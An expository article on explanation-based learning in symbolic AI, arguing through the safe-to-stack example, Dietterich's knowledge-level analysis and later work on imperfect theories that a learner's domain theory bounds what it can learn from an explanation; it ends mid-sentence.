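# Why a learner's background theory bounds what it can learn from explanations of goals

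## How a machine learns from one explained example

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a family of methods in symbolic artificial intelligence, most of them from the 1980s, by which a program learns a general rule from a single example. The program starts with rules and facts about the subject, called its domain theory, or "theory" for short. It uses this theory to prove that the example is an instance of the concept it has to learn. It then keeps the features that the proof used, drops the others, and generalizes the proof to cover other cases of the same kind.

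People often give a reason when they ask for something, and a listener who knows the subject learns more from that reason than one who does not. How much a listener learned from the speaker and how much they already knew is hard to separate in people but fairly easy in an EBL program, because programmers wrote its theory line by line and anyone can compare that theory with what the program concluded. Results from these programs suggest that an explanation can teach a learner only what its own theory lets it derive. If that is right, the same limit should apply when a person explains a goal to a machine.

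### Similarity and derivation

Most early programs that learned from examples needed many of them. Such a program compares the positive examples of a concept with one another and with negative examples, and looks for a description that fits them all. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, call these methods similarity-based. Many descriptions fit any finite set of examples, so the program needs some further basis for preferring one, which the field calls inductive bias. For instance, a designer might allow only certain features in the description. This may work well in practice, but the program cannot justify its generalization.

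In *Explanation-Based Learning*, a survey of the field, Ellman (1987) treats the domain theory as another kind of bias, one that leads the program to favour generalizations the theory can justify. One advantage is that a human expert can read the theory and dispute it before the program receives any examples.

Ellman's own example comes from the card game hearts. Players must follow suit if they can, the highest card of the suit led takes the trick, and the winner gets a penalty point for each heart in it. A student looks over the shoulder of a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. Another player leads the eight of hearts, and the teacher plays the seven rather than the two. The student reasons that it is best to lose this trick because it contains hearts, and to get rid of high cards now because they will win unwanted tricks later. The seven is the highest heart in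 the hand that is certain to lose to the eight.

That reasoning doesn't depend on this being the fourth trick, on anyone's score, or on the teacher's cards in other suits. The student can drop those facts and keep the general rule that, when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose. The rule also applies to positions that look quite different. If the ten of spades and the queen of hearts are on the table, a student holding the ace, eight and four of spades would play the eight. A similarity-based learner that had seen only the teacher's one play could just as well have concluded that sevens are good cards.

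Ellman acknowledges that the EBL literature cites no experiments showing that people learn this way from single examples. His evidence is that textbooks often show a student one worked case, such as a three-bit shift register, and then set a slightly different one as an exercise.

### Four inputs and two steps

The idea goes back at least to STRIPS, a robot planner of 1972 that generalized its own plans, and in the early 1980s several researchers built larger systems independently of one another. Mitchell and colleagues put the common core into one procedure, explanation-based generalization (EBG). It needs four inputs:

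- a definition of the target concept, the concept that the learner is to recognize;
- one training example, which is a positive case of the concept;
- a domain theory from which the learner can prove that the example satisfies the definition;
- an operationality criterion, which fixes the terms in which the learner must express its result.

The last of these is needed because the learner already has a definition of the target concept, but in terms it cannot directly use. Mitchell and colleagues adopt Jack Mostow's earlier definition of operationality, under which a procedure is operational for a particular agent and task if the agent can apply it to that task. Without such a requirement, the program could return the original definition and stop.

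One of Mostow's programs, which Ellman describes at length, illustrates the requirement. A hearts player cannot directly follow the advice "avoid taking points", because the rules do not let anyone refuse a trick and a player can only choose which card to play. The program uses a long series of transformations to rewrite the advice as an instruction to play a low card when following suit in a trick that could contain points. A player can act on the new version, but it is narrower than the original and only approximately right, since a low card sometimes wins.

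Given these inputs, EBG has two steps. In the *explain* step, the program uses its theory to prove that the training example satisfies the definition, and every branch of the proof must end in operational statements. In the *generalize* step, it works out the conditions under which the same proof would hold for other objects. The resulting rule gives sufficient conditions for the target concept, so it may not cover every case.

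### The safe-to-stack example

The standard worked example is about stacking one object on another. The target concept is the set of pairs that are safe to stack. A pair is safe by definition if the lower object is not fragile or the upper object is lighter than the lower one. The learner cannot check either condition directly, because its descriptions of objects contain only features such as colour, volume, density and kind.

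In the training example a red box sits on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1. Each object has an owner. The example includes no weight for the box and none for the table, so the learner has to get the weights from its theory, which contains the following:

```
volume(p, v) and density(p, d)               →  weight(p, v × d)
weight(p, w1) and weight(q, w2) and w1 < w2  →  lighter(p, q)
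is-a(p, end table)                           →  weight(p, 5)   (default)
0.1 < 5
```

From these the program builds a proof in the shape of a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the facts it rests on at the ends of the branches:

```
safe-to-stack(box, table)
└─ lighter(box, table)
   ├─ weight(box, 0.1)
   │  ├─ volume(box, 1)
   │  └─ density(box, 0.1)
   ├─ weight(table, 5)
   │  └─ is-a(table, end table)
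   └─ 0.1 < 5
```

The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5 by default, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The tree includes only three features of the example: the box's volume, its density, and the fact that the lower object is an end table. It leaves out the colours, the owners, and the fact that the upper object is a box.

The proof so far concerns one box and one table. To generalize it, EBG uses a technique called goal regression, which starts from the conclusion and asks at each rule what would have to be true for that rule to deliver it. Let x and y stand for any two objects. For x to be safe on y by this proof, x must be lighter than y. For that, x must have some weight w1 and y some weight w2, with w1 less than w2. In this proof the weight of the upper object came from volume times density, so x needs a volume v and a density d, and w1 becomes v × d. The weight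 of the lower object came from the default for end tables, so y must be an end table, and w2 becomes 5. Putting both values into the comparison leaves v × d < 5, and the learned rule is:

```
volume(x, v) and density(x, d) and v × d < 5 and is-a(y, end table)
    →  safe-to-stack(x, y)
```

A crate of volume 10 and density 0.4 now passes at once, since its weight is 4. A crate of the same volume and density 0.6 does not pass, but the rule does not classify it as unsafe either.

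The program needs the regression because simply replacing each particular value in the proof with a variable fails. Mooney and Bennett (1986), in *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, credit the STRIPS work with showing this. Suppose a robot goes from one room to a second and pushes a box back into the first. Replacing the room names with variables gives a plan in which the robot must always end where it began, although its actions would also let it push the box into a third room. A similar problem arises in the stacking example. The box's volume happens to be 1, so its density and weight are both 0.1, and a program that gave equal values the same variable would end up comparing the density of x with the weight of the table.

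Mitchell and colleagues put more emphasis on the rule's use of a product. A similarity-based program that prefers simple descriptions would have to work through vast numbers of simpler, irrelevant conditions before it tried "volume times density is less than 5". EBG needs no such search, because the multiplication and the number 5 were already in the theory. The example determined which parts of the theory the program combined. (Whether a learner that only combines what it already held has gained any knowledge is disputed.) Without the default weight for end tables, the program would learn nothing from the same red box on the same blue table.

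### DeJong and Mooney's version

Later the same year, DeJong and Mooney (1986), two researchers at the University of Illinois, replied in *Explanation-Based Learning*. They accept the general approach but object that EBG's rules stick too closely to the example. Suppose the theory also contains a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, and the learner meets an ashtray of unknown density. The learner can show from its theory that the ashtray is lighter than an end table, but not from the learned rule, which requires computing the upper object's weight from volume and density, as in the proof about the box.

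DeJong and Mooney's main example is a program that reads a short story about a kidnapping and learns a general plan from it. The derivation is a chain of actions in which each makes a later one possible. Mooney and Bennett, from the same group, use one procedure to generalize both these chains and logical proofs. In the story, the kidnapper telephones the victim's father, and EBG would make the telephone call part of the general plan. DeJong and Mooney point out that a ransom note would have worked too, since the person paying only has to believe that the kidnapper holds the victim.

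DeJong and Mooney's remedy is to store knowledge as schemata, which are general plans such as "capture" or "bargain". When part of the story is a routine instance of a schema, the program drops the details and keeps the schema. Operationality then means whatever the system can already achieve with its schemata, a set that grows as it learns, rather than a fixed input. Instead of using goal regression, the program keeps two lists of substitutions while it builds the derivation, one for the particular story and one for the general case. DeJong and Mooney also want explanations to narrow concepts that have turned out too broad, so they prefer "learning" to "generalization".

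The resulting rules are more general, but the learner must already have the general concepts they use. The program can replace "telephone" with "communicate" only because its theory already lists telephoning as a way of communicating. The two groups agree that learning depends on prior theory.

### Two senses of "explanation"

In all this work, "explanation" has a technical sense. Mitchell and colleagues use it to mean a proof that the learner constructs, and they write that the system must "explain to itself" why the example is an example. The stacking program receives a case and the information that the case is positive, and it must work out why the box is safe on the table. In ordinary speech, an explanation is something that one person gives another. From here on, "derivation" means the proof that the learner builds, and "teacher's explanation" means the reasons that a person states in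 words.

DeJong and Mooney come closest to connecting them when they discuss outside hints. They imagine a learner that knows a fair amount of physics and wants to turn electricity into light. Without help, it faces a search like Edison's and might arrive at the neon lamp. The hint "try tungsten" makes the incandescent bulb much easier to find and the neon lamp less likely. Watching an expert at work is a similar kind of hint, but the learner may copy the expert's wasteful habits.

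A learner given the hint "tungsten" must still show from its own theory why a tungsten filament would glow, and a learner without the physics could not use the hint. The hint therefore affects which derivation the learner finds first, without adding to the derivations it can make. A teacher's explanation can work the same way, but it can also state a fact the learner did not have and so make new derivations possible.

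### The flask and the kettle

An invented example puts the method to work on a person's wishes. A parent says to a household robot: "Bring the flask, not the kettle, because the baby is in the room." The robot's theory contains three rules:

- open vessels with hot contents spill;
- hot spills burn a child who is near;
- the parent wants the child unhurt.

The rules are crude, since most open kettles do not spill, but they are good enough for this example. The target concept is the parent's preference for one vessel over another. The robot's definition is that the parent prefers x to y if bringing y would lead to something the parent wants to avoid and bringing x would not. The training example is the scene itself. The kettle is steel, has no lid and is full of just-boiled water. The flask is green and holds hot tea behind a screwed-in stopper. The baby is on the rug, and it is late afternoon.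 The operational terms are those the robot can check with its sensors, namely whether a vessel is open, whether its contents are hot and whether there is a child in the room.

```
the parent prefers the flask to the kettle
├─ the kettle leads to something the parent wants to avoid
│  ├─ the kettle spills           (it is open, and its contents are hot)
│  ├─ the spill burns the baby    (the baby is a child in the room)
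│  └─ the parent wants the baby unhurt
└─ the flask does not
   └─ the flask is closed, so no spill follows
```

One step in the lower branch does not strictly follow from the rules. There is a rule that open hot vessels spill, but none that closed ones never do. The robot fills the gap by treating whatever it cannot derive as false, a common convention in logic programming. This is convenient, but the less complete the theory is, the more likely the robot is to treat something true as false.

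Generalizing the derivation gives a preference that goes well beyond flasks and kettles:

```
a child is in the room, y is open, y has hot contents, and x is closed
    →  the parent prefers that the robot bring x rather than y
```

The learned rule omits the steel, the green paint, the tea and the hour, and it applies to any child, not just this baby. The next day, with a visiting toddler at the table, the robot will bring soup in a lidded pot and leave the open pan on the stove. If there is no child in the room, the rule does not apply and the robot has no reason to avoid the kettle. The rule also doesn't cover an open jug of cold water. The robot's own rules imply that the jug is harmless, but the derivation relied on the flask being closed, so the jug is in the same position as DeJong and Mooney's ashtray.

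The parent's sentence contained a choice and one fact, that the baby was in the room. If the robot had already seen the baby, even that fact was only a hint about where to look. The parent did not mention heat, lids, burns or wanting the baby unhurt, so the robot had to get all of that from its own theory. A robot without the rule about burns could store the same sentence word for word and still have no grounds for leaving the soup pan on the stove the next day.

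## The argument that an explanation gives the learner no new knowledge

The stacking program finished with a rule it did not have before, and the kitchen robot finished with a preference that extended to soup pans. There is a short argument that neither gained any knowledge, though most people would say that both had learned something. The argument applies to every learner that works only by deriving examples from its own theory.

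### The premises and the proof

The argument depends on the idea of deductive closure. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows logically from them, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Logicians write Cn(T) for the deductive closure of T, where "Cn" stands for "consequences". Let T be the learner's theory, including its definition of the target concept. Let r be the rule that it learns, and let T + r be the theory with that rule added. The argument then runs as follows:

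1. The learner learns only by deriving the example from T.
2. The learned rule r follows from T.
3. The teacher's words add no premise to T.
4. Therefore Cn(T + r) = Cn(T).

In other words, anything the learner could work out after the lesson, it could already have worked out before.

Premise 2 holds even though the proof about the red box used the box's volume and density, which are not in the theory. EBG turns such facts into conditions, so the learned rule is a conditional about any x and y with certain features rather than the red box in particular. The theory alone is enough to prove that conditional.

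Adding r removes nothing from Cn(T), since every proof from T is still a proof from T + r. It also adds nothing. If a statement s has a proof from T + r, replacing each use of r as a premise with the proof of r from T gives a proof of s from T alone. The same substitution works when the learner brings in facts about a new case, so r adds nothing to what the learner could conclude about objects it has not encountered.

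In the stacking example, the proof of r from T is the general version of the tree for the box and the table. It takes four steps: the rule for computing weight, the default for end tables, the rule for "lighter" and the definition of the target concept. These steps can replace the learned rule in any proof. Proving that the crate of volume 10 and density 0.4 satisfies the target concept takes one step with the learned rule and four without it.

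The proof assumes ordinary deductive logic, in which a new premise never removes a conclusion. The default weight for end tables does not fit this assumption well. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the theory also computes weights from volume and density, so a table whose volume and density are known may get two different weights. A sensible program would drop the default for such a table, but the learned rule has no such exception. If an end table weighs only 3, the theory without the default gives no reason to think that a crate of weight 4 is lighter, but the learned rule still counts the stack as safe. Here r does add a conclusion, but an undesirable one. The kitchen robot has a similar problem, because it treated whatever it could not derive as false. If it later learned that a sealed flask can burst, its theory would no longer support the preference for closed vessels, but the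 stored rule would remain.

### Knowledge with no limit on computation

Even if the proof is sound, someone might deny that Cn(T) is a good measure of what a learner knows. The case for using it goes back to Allen Newell's 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed describing a computer system by its knowledge and goals, without regard to its internal structure. An observer treats the system as an agent that follows a principle of rationality. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

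*Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) applied this idea to programs that learn. Dietterich's later rewriting of the paper, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, illustrates it with an agent called Garfield, who is hungry, knows that there is lasagna in the refrigerator and knows how to get it out. Without knowing how his brain works, we can predict that he will eat the lasagna. We can also reason from his behaviour to his goals and knowledge. If Garfield empties the refrigerator and eats everything in it, we ascribe to him a wish for food and the knowledge that the contents are food. But he might instead believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he eats what is inside, so an observer has to choose the most plausible description. Newell called the knowledge level "radically approximate".

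Observing a system only briefly also tends to underestimate what it knows, because it may not have had time to work out what its knowledge implies. Dietterich therefore imagines giving the system infinite computational resources before it acts, and judges what it knows by what it would then do. He finds this idea in Newell's remark that when people say a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing with its current procedures and data would produce the right move. Nobody can run a program forever, but a programmer can often tell from the code whether more time would change its choices.

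On this definition, a program learns at the knowledge level if a description of it that assumes unlimited computation changes over time. The 1986 paper has a stricter test. When an observer ascribes knowledge K1 to a program and later ascribes K2, the program has learned if K2 settles the truth of every sentence that K1 settled and at least one more. A sentence may change from true to false, so learning can include correcting a mistake, but forgetting does not count.

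If a learner's knowledge is a set of logical sentences T, then with unlimited computation it knows Cn(T). If Cn(T + r) = Cn(T), adding r has taught the learner nothing at the knowledge level. The learner may have become faster, which Dietterich calls symbol-level learning because the change shows only in how the program stores and handles its symbols.

### Three kinds of learner

Dietterich uses the stacking program as his example of symbol-level learning. Given enough time, the program can apply its theory to any two objects before anyone shows it an example, so being told that the red box is safe on the table gives it no new information. After learning, it gives the same answers faster.

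The main advantage that Mitchell and colleagues claimed for EBG was that it can justify its generalizations, while similarity-based methods cannot. Dietterich objects that the two kinds of program are meant for different tasks. An EBG program can justify its rule because it already has the right answer. It makes little sense to criticize a program for lacking that kind of justification when it still has to acquire the knowledge from outside.

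His second case is a database written in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical facts and rules. Few people would call it a learning system. The user enters one rule and one fact:

```
man(x)  →  mortal(x)
man(Socrates)
```

If the user now asks whether Socrates is mortal, Prolog returns "yes". If the user asks about Homer, it returns "no", which Dietterich takes to mean that it cannot determine the answer. No amount of computation would help, because nothing in the database implies that Homer is a man. When the user adds that fact, Prolog returns "yes" to the same question.

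This database's deductive closure has grown, so it has learned at the knowledge level, while the stacking program has not. Its new knowledge came from the user, and an observer with the same facts and rules could have predicted every answer. The database could conclude from the new fact about Homer that he is mortal only because it already had the rule about men. Dietterich remarks that new knowledge combined with old can yield more than either would alone. Without outside input, a purely deductive system can only compute the consequences of the facts and rules it already has.

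The third case is ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning general rules from examples. Dietterich gives it objects that differ in colour, size and shape to sort into pretty and ugly. The first example is a small red square that is pretty. ID3 now classifies everything as pretty, including a large black circle. The second example is a large black square that is ugly. ID3 switches to the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly, so it now classifies the large black circle as ugly. Size would have separated the two examples just as well as colour.

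ID3 has acquired beliefs that did not follow from anything it had before. But an observer who knew only its earlier beliefs and its examples could not have predicted which new ones it would adopt. The observer would also have to look inside the program, which stores its rules as decision trees and is biased toward the smallest tree that fits the data.

Dietterich finds it absurd to suppose that such a program deduces its rules from hidden background knowledge. His example is AQ11, a similar program that inferred rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. To deduce those rules, AQ11 would have needed knowledge about soybeans before it received any examples, and different knowledge for each new subject. He conjectures that no single set of beliefs about the world can replace preferences of this sort, because they concern a rule's form (its length, for example)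 and not its content. He allows an exception for a learner that starts with a finite list of candidate concepts and believes that one of them is correct. The examples can then eliminate the others one by one, which is ordinary deduction.

Dietterich's general survey of the field, *Machine Learning*, gives the three groups plainer names: speed-up learning, learning by being told, and inductive learning. EBL as Mitchell and colleagues describe it is speed-up learning. The robot that hears "because the baby is in the room" may be doing speed-up learning or learning by being told, depending on whether it had already noticed the baby.

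### What chess shows about the measure

Mitchell and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accept that EBG only works out what the learner already holds implicitly, but they find this description somewhat misleading. Anyone who has heard the rules of chess knows in principle everything about the game, since even the optimal strategy follows from the rules. Yet nobody would dismiss the discovery of a good chess strategy just because the rules already implied it.

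Dietterich partly concedes the point. He calls it an "unfortunate consequence" of his definition that a program given the rules of chess would also know the optimal strategy. An ideal player would know the outcome of every possible game, but a person who has just heard the rules plays badly. Under this definition, a grandmaster who studies for years has learned nothing at the knowledge level.

He responds by dividing the grandmaster into two parts. One part has the rules and could in principle search through every continuation. The other is a store of patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and it grows with study. Considered by itself, the store learns at the knowledge level. This fits our intuitions better, but whether the grandmaster has learned now depends on where the observer draws the boundary.

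Another option is to change the definition of knowledge. Dietterich describes a proposal by Fagin and Halpern that distinguishes implicit beliefs, which are everything in the deductive closure, from explicit beliefs, which the agent is aware of. A programmer might count a belief as explicit if the program has stored it or can compute it within a fixed time. Under this definition, storing a learned rule can count as gaining knowledge. Dietterich considers it a drawback that the definition no longer distinguishes a program that has become more efficient from one that has acquired a new rule from examples.

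It seems best to treat Cn(T) as an upper limit, since it contains everything a deductive learner could conclude from its theory. A lesson that adds no premise cannot raise that limit, but it may help a great deal in reaching those conclusions in the time available. A robot with three rules could work out that the kettle is dangerous without the parent's help, but one with a hundred thousand rules might still be searching when the water spilled. A few words that direct it to the right derivation, like the hint about tungsten, would then be very useful.

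Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about training examples, which EBG does not need in principle. Suppose a program must recognize cups by sight but starts with a functional definition of a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel. It could translate that definition into visible features without ever seeing a cup, but it would have to go through every possible design, most of which will never exist. Given an example, the program can focus on the kinds of cup it is likely to meet.

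What the learner can learn from an explanation still depends on its theory. Chess is a favourable case because its rules determine the value of every position. Mitchell and colleagues call EBG's dependence on its domain theory a significant limitation. The robot extended its preference to a visiting toddler only because its rule about burns covered children. If the rule had covered only this baby, the robot would have drawn a much narrower lesson from the same sentence.

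### When learned rules slow the learner down

The chess reply rests on the assumption that working out a consequence makes the learner better at its task, which is often but not always true. Minton studied the question with PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that uses EBL to learn control rules, which tell it which step to try next. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) reports that these rules may be of no practical use. The program has to test whether a rule applies before it can benefit from it, and the tests may take more time in total than the rules save. As the program learns more rules, it can become slower than it was before it learned any. Researchers call this the utility problem.

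A rule can be correct and save time whenever it applies, yet still slow the program down overall. Suppose that testing a rule takes 2 milliseconds and the program tests it at 1,000 decisions, for a total of 2,000 milliseconds. If the rule applies at only ten of those decisions and saves 100 milliseconds each time, it saves 1,000 milliseconds, so the program takes a second longer than it would without the rule.

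EBL is prone to this because it takes a rule's conditions from the ends of the branches of a proof, so a long proof tends to produce a long list of conditions. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, note that the resulting expressions can take a lot of computation to use, and they have PRODIGY simplify them. In the 1988 work, the program also estimates how much computation its learned control knowledge uses and how much it saves.

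A rule can also be quick to test and still create unnecessary work. Dietterich reports Richard Keller's example from LEX2, a program that learns when to apply each step of symbolic integration. From the integral of 5x, LEX2 learns to move a constant outside the integral whenever the integrand is a constant times some function. Given the integral of 0 times x², it moves the zero outside and starts integrating x², although the zero makes the result irrelevant. The rule is valid and stated in operational terms, but here it makes the program do more work. Keller concludes that a rule may meet the operationality criterion and still fail to improve performance.

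So adding a valid rule can leave a learner worse off. Its deductive closure stays the same, but it can derive less of it in a given time. This matters for a machine meant to learn from people's reasons over a long period, since it might derive a new rule from every remark and then have to check all these rules before even a simple action.

### Which premises are open to attack

Premise 2 holds in ordinary deductive logic, because EBG builds its rule out of a proof from T. The other two premises are assumptions about the learner and the teacher, and either may be false.

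Premise 1, that the learner learns only by deriving the example, fails when the learner also uses induction. Dietterich's example is LEAP, a program that learns to design computer chips. LEAP uses EBG to derive why a step in an expert's design is legal, and then generalizes the proof. This adds no knowledge, because LEAP could already produce every legal design. But when LEAP designs a chip, it prefers steps of the kind it has seen to other legal steps, on the assumption that the expert's steps were good as well as legal, which its theory does not support. Dietterich says that LEAP's gain in knowledge comes entirely from this preference and not from EBG. The kitchen robot would also be using induction if it concluded from the parent's request that the parent likes flasks.

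Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, attack the premise by letting the theory contain statements that the learner does not yet believe. In their example, a learner thinks that dolphins are fish, and then hears that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. Its theory contains the statements that dolphins are mammals, which it does not believe, and that mammals are warm-blooded. Together these would explain why Fred is warm-blooded, so the learner now has a reason to believe that dolphins are mammals. The derivation adds to what the learner believes, even though it adds nothing to what the theory contains. In the extreme case, a program that could generate every possible statement but believed none of them could learn anything from suitable examples.

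This is a real exception, but it requires someone to supply knowledge of what is plausible. The fact about Fred would fit equally well with dolphins being warm-blooded fish, so Rosenbloom and Aasman require a theory that generates only plausible explanations. The theory also still limits the learner, though less strictly, since the learner cannot come to believe a statement that its theory cannot form.

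Premise 3, that the teacher's words add nothing to T, is false whenever the teacher states something the learner could not have derived. Examples are the fact about Fred's blood, the fact that Homer was a man, and the parent's remark, if the robot had not yet noticed the baby.

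## Faulty and incomplete theories, and how far examples repair them

The stacking program and the kitchen robot could finish their derivations because their theories contained all the rules they needed. Mitchell and colleagues consider such complete theories unrealistic for most real learning tasks. If the theory has gaps or errors, a learner that relies on derivation alone will learn nothing from an example or learn something false. Much later work on EBL therefore dropped premise 1, the assumption that the learner learns only by deriving the example, and used examples to correct the theory or add to it.

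### Kinds of fault

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three problems, one of which is that a theory can be *incomplete*, meaning that the learner cannot prove from it that the example belongs to the target concept. No economic theory, for instance, can prove why a particular share doubled in price within a year. But a learner with a weak theory of economics can still infer that the company's cash on hand may matter and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't, which helps somewhat in generalizing.

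A theory is *intractable* if a proof exists but takes too much computation to find. Quantum physics could in principle explain why a box is safe on a table, but no program could construct that proof. The rules of chess could explain why "pawn to king four" is a good or bad opening move, but nobody explains it that way. People use rougher rules instead, such as "a king surrounded by many friendly pieces is not under threat."

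Finally, a theory is *inconsistent* if contradictory statements follow from it. The end table with two different weights is an example.

Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, object that these categories overlap. Rough rules that make a theory tractable may also make it inconsistent. A gap can have the same effect if the learner treats whatever it cannot derive as false, as the kitchen robot does, because it may then reach a false conclusion that contradicts what it observes. Rajamoney and DeJong also think that the categories leave out some cases, so they divide incompleteness and inconsistency into two types each:

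- **Incomplete, missing knowledge:** the learner lacks a rule or fact and cannot finish the derivation.
- **Incomplete, too little detail:** the learner can finish a derivation, but only by making assumptions, and different assumptions give proofs that cannot all be right.
- **Inconsistent, wrong knowledge:** the theory contains a false rule or fact, which the learner must find and retract.
- **Inconsistent, missing knowledge:** the theory lacks a rule that would have blocked one of the two conflicting conclusions.

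The inconsistency in the end table example comes from missing knowledge, since the theory only needs a rule that a computed weight overrides the default.

### What the learner can notice

A learner has no correct theory to compare its own with, but it can notice when a derivation goes wrong. Rajamoney and DeJong list four symptoms and trace each to its possible causes:

| What the learner notices | Possible fault in the theory |
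|---|---|
| A broken derivation, with a gap between the example and the target concept | A rule or fact is missing |
| A contradiction, with one derivation for a statement and another for its negation | A rule or fact is wrong, or a rule that would defeat one derivation is missing |
| Several rival derivations when only one can be true | The rules lack the detail needed to choose |
| Exhausted time or memory | The rules lack the detail needed to prune the search, or each step is so small that the proof becomes too long |

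Their example of rival derivations is a simple still. Someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second, very cold container. The program has to explain why the amount of this liquid is increasing. From its theory it can derive that a boiling liquid gives off vapour, which raises the pressure, flows into the second container and condenses there. But the theory does not specify which liquid has the lower boiling point, so the program builds three derivations. The unknown liquid is alcohol if alcohol has the lower boiling point, water if water does, and a mixture if the boiling points are equal.

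The program needs to know which derivation is correct, because the procedure is only worth learning if it separates alcohol from water. In a larger task, such as understanding a whole distillery, it would also have to carry all three derivations through every later step. Rajamoney and DeJong's remedy is to have the program design an experiment. It can test the liquid in the second container or compare the two boiling points directly, and either result eliminates two of the three derivations. (Rival derivations of a person's reasons are harder to test.)

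They propose experiments for most of the other symptoms too. If a derivation is broken, the program generates rules that would fill the gap and tests them. If two derivations contradict each other, it tests each link in both until it finds the faulty one. Rajamoney (1989), in *Explanation-based theory revision*, built this approach into COAST, a program that revises theories of physical processes such as evaporation and osmosis. COAST also checks its proposed revisions against its earlier experiences, and if several theories survive, it chooses among them on aesthetic grounds.

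A broken derivation is easy to produce in the kitchen. Suppose that the robot lacks the rule that hot spills burn a child who is near, but still has the other two rules. The parent asks for the flask rather than the kettle because the baby is in the room, and the robot gets this far:

```
the parent prefers the flask to the kettle
└─ the kettle leads to something the parent wants to avoid
   ├─ the kettle spills           (it is open, and its contents are hot)
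   ├─ ?                           (no rule connects a spill with harm to a child)
   └─ the parent wants the baby unhurt
```

The gap is fairly narrow, since the missing rule must connect the spill to the baby being harmed. *Learning from Plausible Explanations* describes a general method for such cases. The learner uses its theory to build a plausible explanation of the example, then extracts from that explanation the rules that would complete it. This is abduction, reasoning from a known conclusion to a hypothesis that would explain it.

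Several rules would complete the robot's derivation. Perhaps hot spills hurt children, or perhaps all spills do, or only spills from steel vessels. Nobody would let the robot find out by experiment, but further examples can help. If the parent lets it carry an open jug of cold water past the baby, the robot can probably drop the rule about all spills. If the parent objects to an open china teapot full of hot tea, steel is not the explanation either. (Asking the parent would be quicker.)

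### When the theory is true but too general

Examples can also help when every derivation succeeds and nothing in the theory is false. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) examines the case where the theory defines a broader concept than the teacher intends.

Their domain is chess. In a knight fork, a knight checks the king while attacking another piece, which it can take once the king has moved. The learner's theory contains the rules of chess and defines a broader concept, any check that forces the king to move and so makes its side lose a piece. The theory does not define a fork. The teacher supplies only positive examples, and the learner has to work out which special case of the broader concept they illustrate.

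Flann and Dietterich's method, induction over explanations, compares the learner's derivations instead of the raw examples. They illustrate it with cups. One cup is plastic and has no handle, and another is china and has one. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It derives from its theory that each object is a cup. The plastic cup is graspable because it is a small cylinder of insulating material, and the china cup because it has a handle.
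2. It keeps the part that the derivations share. Both include the conclusion that the object is graspable, but for different reasons, so the learner keeps the conclusion and drops the reasons.
3. It compares the particular values that fill the shared part. If a value is the same in every example, the learner makes it a condition. If two values always match each other within an example, it requires them to be equal.

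In the plastic cup the sides and the bottom are both plastic, and in the china cup they are both china. The learner concludes that the concept covers only cups made of a single material. This does not follow from the theory, which also allows a cup with plastic sides and a metal bottom. The learner reached its conclusion by assuming that the match is no coincidence, so it has learned something at the knowledge level.

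With this theory of cups, deriving a single example can produce only two different definitions. Keeping the shared part of several derivations adds a third, and the extra step of comparing the values raises the total to 58.

Flann and Dietterich tested the method in a program, Wyl2, on five chess concepts, using two theories of chess, one of which another researcher wrote independently. Induction over explanations learned all five concepts correctly with both theories, from 50 random examples of each concept. The methods that only generalized derivations never learned any kind of fork correctly, and usually returned the broader concept. No rule of chess requires that the piece giving check also make the capture, so no derivation from those rules includes that condition. A designer could write it into the theory, but would have to know in advance what the program was supposed to learn.

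The method needs few examples. After five random examples of a knight fork, Wyl2 had a 90% chance of having learned exactly the right concept, and after eight, a 99% chance. ID3, which uses no background theory, needed 3,327 examples to classify positions with 90% accuracy, a less demanding standard.

A small calculation, based on Flann and Dietterich's model, explains why so few are enough. Suppose that the shared part of the derivations has k features that do not matter to the concept, and that each feature takes one of d equally likely values. The learner drops a feature as soon as two examples differ in it. The chance that a given feature has the same value in all of m examples is (1/d)^(m−1), so the chance that the learner has dropped all k features is:

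```
(1 − (1/d)^(m−1))^k
```

With ten such features and eight values each, five examples give a probability of 99.8%. With a hundred such features, six examples still give 99.7%. Learning takes more examples when some values are rare. Only one in ten forks against the king uses a knight, and Wyl2 needed 21 or 22 examples for a 90% chance of learning that a fork can involve any type of piece.

These numbers depend on a theory that already specifies which features are worth comparing. Flann and Dietterich call this a semantic bias. It is weaker than the bias of a method that uses derivations alone, since the examples can add conditions that no proof contains. But the learner can only narrow the concept that its theory defines, so an object that the theory wrongly excludes stays excluded.

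### When part of the concept has no explanation

Some features of a concept have no explanation in the theory. A birthday party includes rituals that serve no practical goal, and doctors recognize some diseases partly by symptoms that nobody can explain. Mooney (1993) gives examples like these in *Induction Over the Unexplained* to motivate the IOU method, which derives one part of a concept from the theory and learns the rest by induction.

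Mooney also uses cups, but here the theory defines a drinking vessel, which could equally be a mug or a shot glass. The learner receives two cups as positive examples and a shot glass, a mug and a can as negative ones, each described by eleven features. IOU first lists the features that the theory uses in any proof. There are eight, including a flat bottom, a handle and light weight. It then discards the can, because the theory already excludes it. (The can has no handle and does not insulate, so nobody could hold it with a hot drink inside.)

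IOU removes all eight explained features from the remaining objects, leaving colour, volume and shape. It passes these to ID3, which finds that both cups have a small volume, while the shot glass is tiny and the mug is large. The final definition of a cup is a drinking vessel of small volume. When Mooney ran ID3 on the full descriptions of all five objects, it defined a cup as either red, or white with a handle.

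Mooney explains the saving with a result from learning theory. Any learner that is to have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to:

```
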